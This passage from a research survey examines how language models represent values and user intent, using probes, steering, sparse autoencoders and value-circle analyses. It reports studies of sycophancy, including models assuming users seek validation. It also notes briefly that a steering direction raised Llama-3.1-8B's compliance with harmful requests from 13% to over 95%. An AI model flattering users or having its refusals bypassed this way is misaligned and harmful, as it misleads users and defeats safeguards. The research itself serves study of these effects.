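Murthy and colleagues argue that cognitive models suit this purpose because they explain the structure of human behaviour, and language models learn from records of that behaviour. They also compare learning from human feedback to the listener's inference about the speaker's motives. The method shows a trade-off between values that a single helpfulness rating would not show, and it works on commercial models whose hidden states outsiders cannot record. Two of the researchers, Murthy and Qian, also propose using such theories to guide work on internal mechanisms in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025).

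They acknowledge that each cognitive model covers a narrow situation, that the approximate fitting procedure may be unstable, and that the three human goals may not best describe a language model. They tried to replace the fixed list of phrases with ones the language models wrote, but the small models' phrases did not cover the full range of opinions. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) had more success with generated alternatives in a guessing game, where adding rational speech act reasoning improved language models' clues. The fixed list also leaves out most of what people do to be polite. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and language models write freely, only 35 of 1,248 replies used the kind of negation the theory was built to explain.

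These results are indirect evidence about reward. The researchers fitted the theory to policies' answers, which depend on the starting model as well as the reward. They did not fit it to ArmoRM's scores or examine hidden states. One result does suggest that the reward model had an influence. All four PPO runs ended with φ near 0.7, while DPO moved Qwen's φ almost to 1 and left Llama more balanced. A shared reward model could explain why the PPO runs converged, but so could other differences between PPO and DPO.

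A fitted weight may also describe behaviour without corresponding to anything inside the network. The fitting procedure would return weights even for a program that looked up one stock phrase for each star rating, although such a program does not balance one goal against another. Even in a network that follows the theory, a weight stays the same from cake to cake while the speaker's goal is fixed, so a linear probe trained on many cakes under a single goal could not learn to read it.

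The three utilities make better probe targets because they differ between phrases. A researcher could have ArmoRM score all eight phrases for every star rating, fit the theory to those scores, and probe ArmoRM's hidden states for each utility. The theory predicts that changing the cake's true rating changes the informational utility of "amazing" but not its social utility, so moving the rating information from one prompt to another should change the score only through informational utility.

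### Probing for what a writer wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied hidden states directly, using a simpler idea than the polite-speech model. People who share something they have made may want recognition or criticism, but language models often criticize either way. Kwon asked whether the models fail to detect the person's intent or detect it but don't act on it.

The messages came in pairs that differed only in the opening and shared an ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening, the writer was proud of the birdhouse, and in the other, they asked for blunt criticism. There were 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent. Kwon recorded the hidden state just before the reply, trained a linear classifier on seven pairs of wordings to distinguish the two intents, and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words did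 no better than chance on this test, so vocabulary alone could not explain any success by the hidden-state classifier.

In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24. Kwon then varied the models and the messages:

| What the probe separates | Models | Probe accuracy | Word-count accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated wish for recognition or criticism | 6 | 100% | 46–48% |
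| The same, with an explicit request in both messages | 4 | 96–100% at the best layer | 69% |
| The same wish, implied by context | 6 | 87–95% | 65% |
| Implied wish for support or for solutions | 6 | 71–86% | 57% |

Two pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions reached 99% on the stated wish, so models can make this distinction before preference training.

The results for stated wishes show that the network tracks what the writer said, which is a weaker ability than inferring what the writer meant. The implied wishes come closer to testing pragmatic inference. Kwon implied them through contexts such as a birthday present for the writer's mother, which suggests a wish for recognition, or a portfolio, which suggests a wish for criticism. But a probe could succeed on these examples just by distinguishing personal from professional settings.

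To check whether the probe was detecting warmth rather than intent, Kwon trained it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Accuracy was 83% in Qwen-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 50%, so the evidence that the probe detects intent is much stronger for Qwen-3B. The probe's targets were yes-or-no labels that Kwon assigned. The listener in the polite-speech model would instead give a probability for each motive, which would allow a more exact comparison.

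### From representing an intent to acting on it

Although the probe was perfect on stated wishes in all six models, their replies did not always respect them. The table shows how often the models withheld feedback from writers who wanted recognition, first by default and then after Kwon steered the hidden states towards that intent:

| Model | Default | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
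| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Kwon scored replies with a list of phrases that offer feedback. Three people, including Kwon, judged 60 replies without knowing which came from steered models, and their majority verdict matched the list 88% of the time.

For the first three models in the table, the improvement was too large for the choice of messages to explain. In Qwen-3B, an explicit instruction to respect the writer's wish worked about as well as steering, at 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45%.

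In Qwen-3B, steering with the difference between the average hidden states for the two intents had no useful effect at layer 24, where the probe first reached 100%. Steering with the probe's weight vector at layer 30 did work. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found roughly the opposite for truthfulness and sentiment. In three language models, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in averages than the best probing directions were, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The later layer may therefore explain Kwon's success better than the type of direction, but Kwon did not test the two changes separately.

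To check that the learned direction itself mattered, Kwon steered 24 replies towards criticism and 24 towards recognition, then counted how many more offered feedback when steered towards criticism. The difference was 14 replies in Qwen-3B and 16 in Qwen-7B. The largest differences among 48 random directions of the same length were 13 and 15, only one reply smaller in each model. In longer replies from Qwen-3B, the difference fell to 4, while random directions reached 12. Steering between support and solutions failed this check altogether.

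It is also unclear whether the direction represents the writer's intent or simply suppresses feedback. Kwon argues that it represents intent because it was nearly at right angles to a direction that tracked whether replies contained feedback. But later layers can turn a direction into a change in behaviour whatever its angle to other directions at the layer where it is added. When Kwon applied the same steering where writers had asked for criticism, the share of replies containing criticism fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, but only from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon interprets this as the added intent overriding the request, but simple suppression would also produce the Qwen results.

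In Qwen-3B, steering at layer 24 left the default rate almost unchanged, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Kwon describes the network as representing the intent before routing it into the reply. Kwon acknowledges that many features, including ones that a network uses normally, become readable before steering on them works, so this gap does not by itself show that the network ignored the intent.

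### When the inferred intent is wrong

A network can also act on a mistaken idea of what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to describe the likely state of mind of people seeking personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. The researchers also had the models rate users on nine dimensions, such as wanting emotional support or information, and trained linear probes to predict these ratings from their hidden states.

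Steering along the probes' directions changed how sycophantic the replies were. The changes matched the researchers' predictions for every dimension except wanting objectivity, where the effect was the opposite of what they predicted. People said they expected objective information more often when asking an AI a question than when asking another person the same question. Cheng and colleagues think the models carry over the norms of conversations between people. The probe targets came from the models' own descriptions, so the probes show what the models inferred about users, which may differ from what the users wanted.

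Neither Kwon nor Cheng and colleagues tested a reward model, but the birdhouse messages could be used to test one. A researcher could score two replies, one that congratulates the writer and one that suggests improvements, after each of the two openings. If the score depends on the writer's intent, congratulations should score higher after the proud opening and suggestions should score higher after the request for criticism. If suggestions score higher both times, even though a probe can separate the two intents, training a policy on those scores could teach it to give feedback nobody asked for.

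## Prediction errors and value signals in language models

The theories so far describe how people convey what they value, whereas temporal difference learning describes how a learner comes to value things by trial and error. It belongs here because it has come closest to a full causal test inside a language model. Researchers have found features that resemble its variables, changed them, and measured the effects on later variables and on behaviour.

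### Learning from changes in expectation

The slot-machine rule in the first section compares each payout with an expectation, but it cannot credit a choice that pays off several steps later. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, counts the value of the next situation as part of the payout:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\delta$$

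*V*(*s*) is the learner's estimate of the total reward to come from situation *s*, *r* is the reward for this step, and *s*′ is the next situation. As before, γ discounts future rewards and α sets the speed of learning. The prediction error δ is positive when things go better than expected, even if the only improvement is in expected future reward.

Suppose an animal sees a light, hears a tone, hears a click and then gets juice worth 1. All values start at 0, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5:

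| Trial | Error, light to tone | Error, tone to click | Error, click to juice | New values of light, tone, click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 |

The error first appears when the juice arrives, then spreads back towards the light. After many trials, all three values approach 1 and the errors approach 0. If the juice then does not arrive, the error at that step is −1.

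Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons signal this error. In monkeys, these neurons respond to unexpected juice. Once a cue reliably predicts the juice, they respond to the cue instead, and they fire less than usual if the expected juice does not come. Their response also varies with how much the animal wants the reward. In auction experiments summarised in *Dopamine neurons code internal subjective reward value in BDM auction-like mechanism*, it varied with both the monkey's bid and the amount of reward.

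The theory does not fully explain how brains learn value. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from two macaques playing a game with two stages of choice. Value signals in the caudate, a region deep in the brain, flipped after a rare transition between the stages. This suggests that the animals also used knowledge of how the game worked, which the simple rule above does not include.

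### Prediction errors in Llama 3 70B

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (October 2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for the same variables in Llama 3 70B, a Meta model trained to predict text. The model's weights stayed fixed during the experiments, so it could learn only from the record of earlier events in its prompt.

The researchers compared Llama with Q-learning, a form of temporal difference learning that gives each action its own value:

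$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 blocks, or layers, for each of three tasks, and looked for features that rose and fell with the prediction error:

| Task | What Llama had to do | Correlation of features with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | Choose left or right twice to earn points | 0.58 for the best feature |
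| Grid | Predict the moves of a Q-learning agent on a 5 × 5 grid | At least 0.75 for four chosen features |
| Word graph | Predict the next word in a random walk among 15 words | 0.60 for the best match |

In the two-step game, Llama often learned the best choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a model that ignored future rewards (misfit scores of 2,729 and 2,864). The difference is small, since the experiment included 4,600 to 6,000 choices made by Llama, and Q-learning gave each one a probability only about 2% or 3% higher on average. The two cognitive models make similar predictions about the second choice, which earns points immediately.

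The matching feature in this game was in block 34. Its activation jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the routes partway through, as the theory predicts. But the researchers compared the feature with the error averaged over the last four transitions, and they chose four partly because it fitted Llama's hidden states well. The correlation would have been stronger evidence if they had chosen that number from behaviour alone.

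On the grid, Llama predicted the agent's moves better with the true rewards than with random ones. Reversing the signs of the rewards hurt its predictions less than removing the rewards did. Llama may therefore have used the rewards partly as a label for the goal, without treating +1 as good and −1 as bad.

The word graph had no rewards, and its words formed three groups, with most links inside a group. Temporal difference learning can learn such a structure by building a table, called the successor representation, that estimates how often each word will appear in the near future. Features in Llama correlated with this table at up to 0.62, compared with 0.49 for a simple table of which word follows which. For the corresponding errors, the correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a measure of how surprising each word was. These comparisons with a rival theory are more informative than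 the correlations alone.

### What the interventions changed

In the two-step game, setting the block 34 feature to zero lowered Llama's earnings and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. Setting the feature to −10 weakened the match between later features and both the action values and the errors. On the grid, zeroing the four features in four blocks made Llama worse at predicting the agent's moves. In the word graph, zeroing one feature in block 64 lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest possible accuracy was 25%, because each word had four equally likely successors. The match with the successor representation also weakened, although features that tracked the error soon reappeared in later blocks.

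These results give stronger evidence than a probe would, because changing one of the theory's variables disrupted another that depends on it. But the theory also predicts the direction and size of the effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, adding 2 to the error after a choice should raise the value of that choice by 0.2. Llama should then make that choice more often, and the values of unrelated choices should not change. Demircan and colleagues found worse performance and weaker correlations, which general disruption could also produce.

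As a control in the first two tasks, the researchers zeroed the features least correlated with the error, which had little effect. This control is limited because those features may be mostly inactive anyway. A better one would zero features that are about as active as the error-correlated ones but unrelated to reward.

The type of autoencoder that Demircan and colleagues used, which penalizes total activity, is less of a worry. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the features with the largest effects in another type, TopK autoencoders, often did not reappear after retraining. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. The cause was massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the hidden state. Autoencoders that penalize total activity did not have this problem, and at least 95% of their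 top 50 features reappeared in each of the eight models tested.

### Errors that a network stores but does not use

Theoretical work shows how a language model's architecture could carry out temporal difference learning. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. As *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, they proved that with certain weights, each layer of a simplified transformer performs one round of learning on all the steps in the prompt:

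$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\sum_i\left(R_{i+1}+\gamma\,w_l^{\top}\phi_{i+1}-w_l^{\top}\phi_i\right)\phi_i$$

Here φ*ᵢ* lists the features of situation *i*, and *w*ₗ holds the weights that turn features into values after *l* layers. The term in brackets is the prediction error. This proves that such a network can exist, but not that Llama is one. In Llama, features that match the theory's values develop gradually from block to block, which is consistent with this mechanism but also with many others.

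A network may also encode an error without using it. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear in one sentence structure more than another. Editing a direction for verb bias changed which structures language models produced. The same internal vectors contained error signals that could have driven learning from the prompt, but those signals did not causally affect what the models produced. A correlation like the one in block 34 could therefore arise in a network that never learns from the error.

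Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) provide the best steering evidence for value, as opposed to prediction error, in *The Value Axis*. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1. They then ran Qwen3-8B on the text and subtracted its average hidden state before the rule was satisfied from its average afterwards. The "after" words always come later in the paragraph, so the resulting direction might partly track position. But it also separated correct code from scrambled code, and problems where the model's stated confidence was high from those where it was low.

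Adding this direction while the model solved competition mathematics problems made it backtrack less, and subtracting it made it backtrack more. A learner that estimates its chance of success should behave this way, since a low estimate is a reason to try something else. Jiang and colleagues also asked the model whether its unfinished solution would be correct. Adding the direction made it answer "yes" more often. The effect reversed when they asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, so the direction does more than promote the word "yes".

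They then trained 50 copies of the model on preference pairs, each to prefer a particular word. The share of tests in which the preferred word had the highest value on the axis rose from 21% to 36.2%. When asked to use their preferred word in variable names, these models wrote code with fewer comments, as also happened under upward steering. Preference training can thus change an internal value signal that the loss does not include, at least in a policy.

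### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that a small set of neurons (individual entries of the hidden state) in each layer predicts whether a language model will answer correctly. It calls these "value neurons". The name can be confusing because *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* uses it for neurons connected with broad human values.

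The researchers used temporal difference learning to train a small nonlinear probe to predict the final reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This method adjusts the probe to reduce its prediction errors from each token to the next. Its use here is not evidence that the language model itself learns that way.

The probe was tested on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The neurons with the smallest weights in the probe were then removed, without retraining the probe. Its predictions stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the neurons left, across several sizes of Qwen model and in Llama, Phi and Gemma models.

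This shows that a few neurons are enough, but the other 99% may also carry the information. In the SparseRM experiments described earlier, random directions predicted preferences nearly as well as selected ones. Training a probe on a random 1% of neurons would test whether the value neurons are more informative than others.

The value neurons' predictions were modestly accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, they ranked a solved problem above an unsolved one 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone reached 62% and beat the value neurons on both benchmarks for the smallest model, so the probe may partly be detecting how hard the question looks. At the end of the answer, the value neurons' accuracy was mostly above 80% in four models.

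The researchers looked for neurons whose activity tracks changes in the model's chance of success, which they call dopamine neurons. If a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.7, the prediction error is about 0.4. The activity of one neuron in layer 5 of a Qwen model peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. In a later revision, they trained a probe on prediction errors estimated from sampled solutions. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and these estimates averaged only 0.28 across layers, even at the best cut-off for excluding small errors.

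The dopamine probe was still useful for choosing among possible continuations. At each paragraph break, a model wrote four and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for the best alternative. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, from 90.7% to 94.4%.

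### What lost accuracy can show

The most striking result came from zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 75.2% on MATH500 when intact:

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

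The model clearly depends on these neurons, but not necessarily because they encode value. A model that lost only its estimate of success might abandon good attempts or persist with bad ones, but it should still be able to add and multiply. The fall to 1.2% looks more like a general breakdown.

Factual recall largely survived, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons have a specific role. But general damage could also impair mathematics much more than recall, because a factual answer takes a few tokens and a mathematics solution takes hundreds. If damage adds a 0.3% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 5-token answer avoids such a mistake 98.5% of the time and a 400-token answer about 30% of the time.

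Neurons with unusually large values could cause such damage. Zeroing an entry that averages 100 and varies by 2 changes the hidden state enormously, even if only the small variation carries information about success. Xu and colleagues tested this in layer 2 by zeroing other sets that earlier studies had singled out, including massive activations and "rogue dimensions", entries that dominate comparisons between hidden states:

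| What they zeroed | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Massive activations | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

In that layer, large values alone do not explain the loss. But the value neurons did by far the most damage in layer 5, where the researchers did not run these controls. Delisle and Tan found that early layers create massive activations, and that the Qwen model from which this one descends has some of the strongest they measured. The large values may therefore appear only after layer 2. Xu and colleagues accept that large activations and the probe's stability across sets of sampled answers remain possible confounds. They credit Nell Watson's independent preregistered replication with improving their understanding of the results.

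The value neurons (the top 1%) in the original Qwen model and in a version trained by reinforcement learning overlap enough to imply that about 44% are shared, compared with 1% by chance. This overlap does not distinguish between inherited neurons that encode value and inherited neurons that just have large activations, since either would produce it.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a much smaller network that plays Pong with only three active neurons in one layer. The activity of one neuron carries almost no information about which way to move but has a correlation of 0.52 with expected reward. Removing this neuron lowered the score from +19.4 to +7.4. The researchers identified it as a value neuron from the correlation; the drop in score could not have shown that it represents value. The network was trained with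 PPO, which uses value estimates only during training, so removing the neuron must have hurt play by changing the choice of moves.

Random neurons are also too weak a control, since removing them hardly affects the model. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong et al., 2026) tested whether certain neurons serve grammar by comparing them with control neurons whose removal harmed general text prediction equally. Removing the grammar neurons did more damage to grammar and less to other tasks than removing the controls. A similar test for value would match value neurons with controls whose removal does equal overall damage, then check whether only the value neurons affect decisions such as when to backtrack. Replacing each neuron's activity with its average, instead of zero, would also remove the information about success without removing a large constant part of the activity.

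### What the biological names add

If a neuron in a language model signals prediction error as dopamine neurons do, its response should move from the reward to an earlier cue as the model learns, fall when an expected reward fails to arrive, and grow with the size of the surprise. The case studies of individual neurons fit part of this pattern. But every reward was either 0 or 1, so the experiments could not test whether the response depends on reward size.

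Readers can also infer more from the names "value neuron" and "dopamine neuron" than the evidence supports. Xu and colleagues showed that zeroing 20% of the value neurons disrupted the activity of a dopamine neuron in a later layer. In temporal difference learning, the error must also change the learner's later values, and Demircan and colleagues came closer to showing that effect. Xu and colleagues describe the names as analogies for the neurons' computational roles and do not claim a biological correspondence.

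### Which steps carry over to reward models

A reward model usually scores a finished answer written by someone else. It makes no choices and receives no points while reading, so its score cannot show whether it learns from reward as Llama did in the two-step game. The closest equivalent to a value signal is the expected final score given the part of the answer read so far, rather than the model's own chance of success. A researcher could estimate this by sampling many endings, scoring each and averaging the scores. The prediction error at a token is the change in that average when the token is added.

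Standard reward models do not output the expected final score partway through an answer. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) compared the scores of preferred and rejected answers at their halfway points. Seven ordinary reward models scored the preferred answer higher 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% at the end. This gap is unsurprising because training uses only the score at the final token. The hidden states may still encode the expected score in a direction that the reward head does not use, and a probe could test this.

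Nikulkov added two penalties to the usual loss. With *r*ₖ for the score after token *k* and *r*_K for the final score, they are

$$\sum_k(r_k-r_K)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_k(r_{k-1}-r_k)^2$$

The first pulls each score towards the final one, and the second is a squared temporal difference error with no discount and no intermediate reward. In both, training holds the later score fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Accuracy halfway through rose to between 58% and 89%, while accuracy at the end barely changed. When one of these models was given a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, its score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. The developer trained the value estimate into the model, so finding it in the scores is expected.

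Probing, ablation and steering also work on reward models, which have the advantage of outputting a number that a theory can predict. Researchers need to choose the ablation method carefully. Tanwar and Atanasova compared zeroing neurons in reward models with replacing their activations with average values, and preferred zeroing because its effects varied less. For the reason given above, this does not make zeroing better at isolating value.

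The Fibonacci list could be used to test whether the prediction error is a variable inside the network or only a difference that a researcher can calculate. The researcher would find a direction for the error at the wrong number, remove it there, and run the model on the rest of the list. If the model updates a running estimate, the later scores should stay higher than they were without the removal. If it reassesses the whole text at every token, the score should drop again at the next number.

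## The circular structure of human values in language models

In temporal difference learning, value means expected reward. Psychologists also use the word for the broad goals that guide people's choices. In 1992 Shalom Schwartz proposed ten such goals and arranged them in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides are in tension. Someone who wants power (status and control over people and resources) will often want achievement too. But pursuing power can conflict with universalism, a commitment to equality and justice for everyone.

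The values also form four larger groups: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism lies between the first two groups.

### What the circle predicts

A list of ten labels predicts at most that a probe can find each one. The circle also predicts how similar every pair should be. If *n* values are evenly spaced, and *k* is the number of steps between values *i* and *j* by the shorter route, the predicted similarity is

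$$T_{ij}=\cos\left(\frac{360^\circ}{n}\,k_{ij}\right)$$

With 20 values, this gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. A single ordering therefore predicts all 190 pairwise similarities.

The prediction could also easily fail, because ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, ignoring rotations and mirror images (the formula for *n* items is (*n* − 1)!/2). The test of Moral Foundations Theory described earlier had only ten possible groupings.

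Spacing the values evenly around the circle is a simplification. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues note in *Steering Geometry* (2026) that even people's questionnaire answers reproduce the circle only approximately, so there is no reason to expect a network to match it perfectly.

### The circle in questionnaire answers

Language models can reproduce the circle in their answers when a prompt supplies the values. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or another of the ten values. Each model then answered a standard 40-item values questionnaire 100 times per prompt. They treated the answers as a population and mapped the correlations between the values in two dimensions. After Procrustes alignment with a map from human studies, the fit ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

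The prompts make this result easier to achieve. The prompt for power mentions prestige and control over people, and respondents to the questionnaire say how closely they resemble people with various goals. A model only needs to recognise which descriptions fit the role. This is first-grade evidence about the model's knowledge of what such a person would say.

### Directions for ten values

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for the circular structure of human values in hidden states. They gave language models 26,334 questions from real conversations, once without instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed that value. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each reply, then subtracted the mean for replies that did not express the value from the mean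 for replies that did. This gave two directions per value, one for unprompted and one for prompted expression.

They split each pair of vectors into a shared direction and a difference direction. When the two vectors have the same length, the shared direction lies halfway between them and the difference direction points from one to the other. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the shared direction is along (2, 1) and the difference direction is along (1, −2).

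In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two dimensions explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared directions. Ten unrelated directions would give about 22%, because their variance would spread evenly over nine dimensions. The shared directions therefore lie close to a plane, but this figure does not show their order within it.

To test the order, the researchers used Procrustes alignment with the theoretical circle, for the four groups and then for all ten values. They compared the fit (R²) with the fit for random directions and for shuffled labels:

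| Model | Four groups | Random | Shuffled | Ten values | Random | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The fit of 0.6 to 0.7 for the four groups is not far above the 0.53 to 0.56 that random directions reach. Four points can be arranged around a circle in only three different orders, so a good fit by chance is common.

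The ten values provide a harder test, and there two of the three models barely beat random directions. Han and colleagues emphasise that all three beat shuffled labels, and report confidence intervals that do not overlap. But the interval for shuffled labels in Qwen2.5-7B runs only from 0.160 to 0.181. That is far too narrow to describe individual shuffles, so it must describe their average. If the positions are roughly normally distributed and equally spread in both dimensions, the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as a given R² is approximately

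$$1-\left(1-e^{-(n-1)R^2}\right)^2$$

For *n* = 10, this formula gives an average fit of 0.167, which matches the table. It also implies that about one shuffle in seven would fit as well as the true order does in Qwen2.5-7B, and about one in five would in the other two models. By this estimate, none of the three results for ten values is statistically significant, so the study's evidence for the circle is weaker than the 72.5% suggests.

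The difference directions did not form a circle, and two dimensions explained much less of their variance. They seem to reflect obedience to instructions more than any value. When the researchers added the average difference between the prompted and unprompted directions to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled in at least one of nine attempts rose from 13% to over 95%. This comparison shows that the extraction procedure does not produce a circle from every set of ten directions, but it does not compensate for a poor fit to the true order.

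### Twenty values and seven steering methods

Abootorabi and colleagues tested a finer version of the theory, with 20 values and more ways of finding directions. They assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer neutral towards it. About 97% came from a dataset of arguments that people had labelled with Schwartz's values. For each value, they used 200 examples to find a direction that steers a model towards answers that express it.

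Four of their seven methods start from differences between the hidden states for the two kinds of answer. The other three search for any direction that makes the model choose the desired answer. The researchers subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each one, calculated all 190 cosine similarities, and correlated their ranks with the theory's predictions. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracy measured by how often the model chose the answer that expressed the target value:

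| Source of the directions | Correlation, pretrained | Correlation, instruction-tuned | Accuracy gain, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Difference in average hidden states | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 points |
| Difference in sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 points |
| Optimised to produce the answer | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 points |
| Optimised on preference pairs | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 points |

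The optimised directions steered almost as well as the others but hardly followed the circle. A direction can therefore control whether a model expresses a value without reflecting how the model relates that value to others.

Larger models matched the theory better. With the difference-in-averages method, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the largest, and from 0.13 to 0.41 in the Gemma 3 family. Instruction tuning weakened the match under every method, which matters here because many reward models start from instruction-tuned models.

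The researchers report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the correlation of 0.51, but this overstates the certainty because it comes from an ordinary significance test. A Mantel test would be more appropriate, and a correlation this high might well be significant under it.

A more serious concern is that the dataset's labels may have helped create the circle. Its 25,517 labelled examples come from at most 9,324 arguments, so each argument appears under at least 2.7 values on average. If every argument contributed its own unrelated direction, two values that shared 30% of their examples would have a similarity of 0.3, whatever the network had learned about values. Annotators are likely to give one argument several compatible labels, so neighbouring values on the circle would share more examples than opposite ones.

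Abootorabi and colleagues partly tested this by choosing single-label examples where possible, which made up about half of the data. The highest correlation in the table fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the baseline without steering fell from 0.22 to 0.12. They attribute both drops to the changed sample, but having fewer shared labels would also lower both numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in averages fell less, from 0.50 to 0.43. A dataset made entirely of single-label examples would show how much of the circular structure remains without shared labels.

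The researchers also steered the models towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. This test comes closer to the third grade of evidence because the theory predicts which effects should be larger. A score of 1 means that the average effect decreases with every step round the circle. The four methods based on hidden-state differences scored 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. The three optimised methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama.

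Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but they measure effects relative to the average. Suppose steering towards achievement raises accuracy on power by 8 points and on universalism by 2, when the average gain is 5. After the researchers subtract the average, power has an effect of +3 and universalism −3, although accuracy rose on both. The test questions also come from the same labelled arguments, so shared labels could produce some of the pattern.

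### What word use could explain

Even if a better dataset confirmed the circle, the circle might reflect only how people write. Power and achievement come up together in stories about ambitious people, and tradition and conformity appear together in discussions of family and religion. A network trained to predict text would give related values similar hidden states even if nothing in it favoured one value over another. People with no desire for power can predict what an ambitious colleague will want, so knowing how values fit together does not require having them.

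Some versions of this explanation are too simple, because the directions do not depend on particular English words. When Abootorabi and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every question and answer, the correlation for the difference in averages stayed at 0.46 in Qwen. Han and colleagues found directions in English text and used them to raise the same values in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean questionnaires. But a paraphrase keeps the topic, and writers in all five languages may associate values in similar ways.

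Reblitz-Richardson attributes the organisation of his six moral directions to statistics of the training text. This is an interpretation, since his experiments measured hidden states and not patterns in the text. It is consistent with the timing, though, as the average similarity between the directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.31 after 2,000 steps of ordinary text prediction, without any human feedback.

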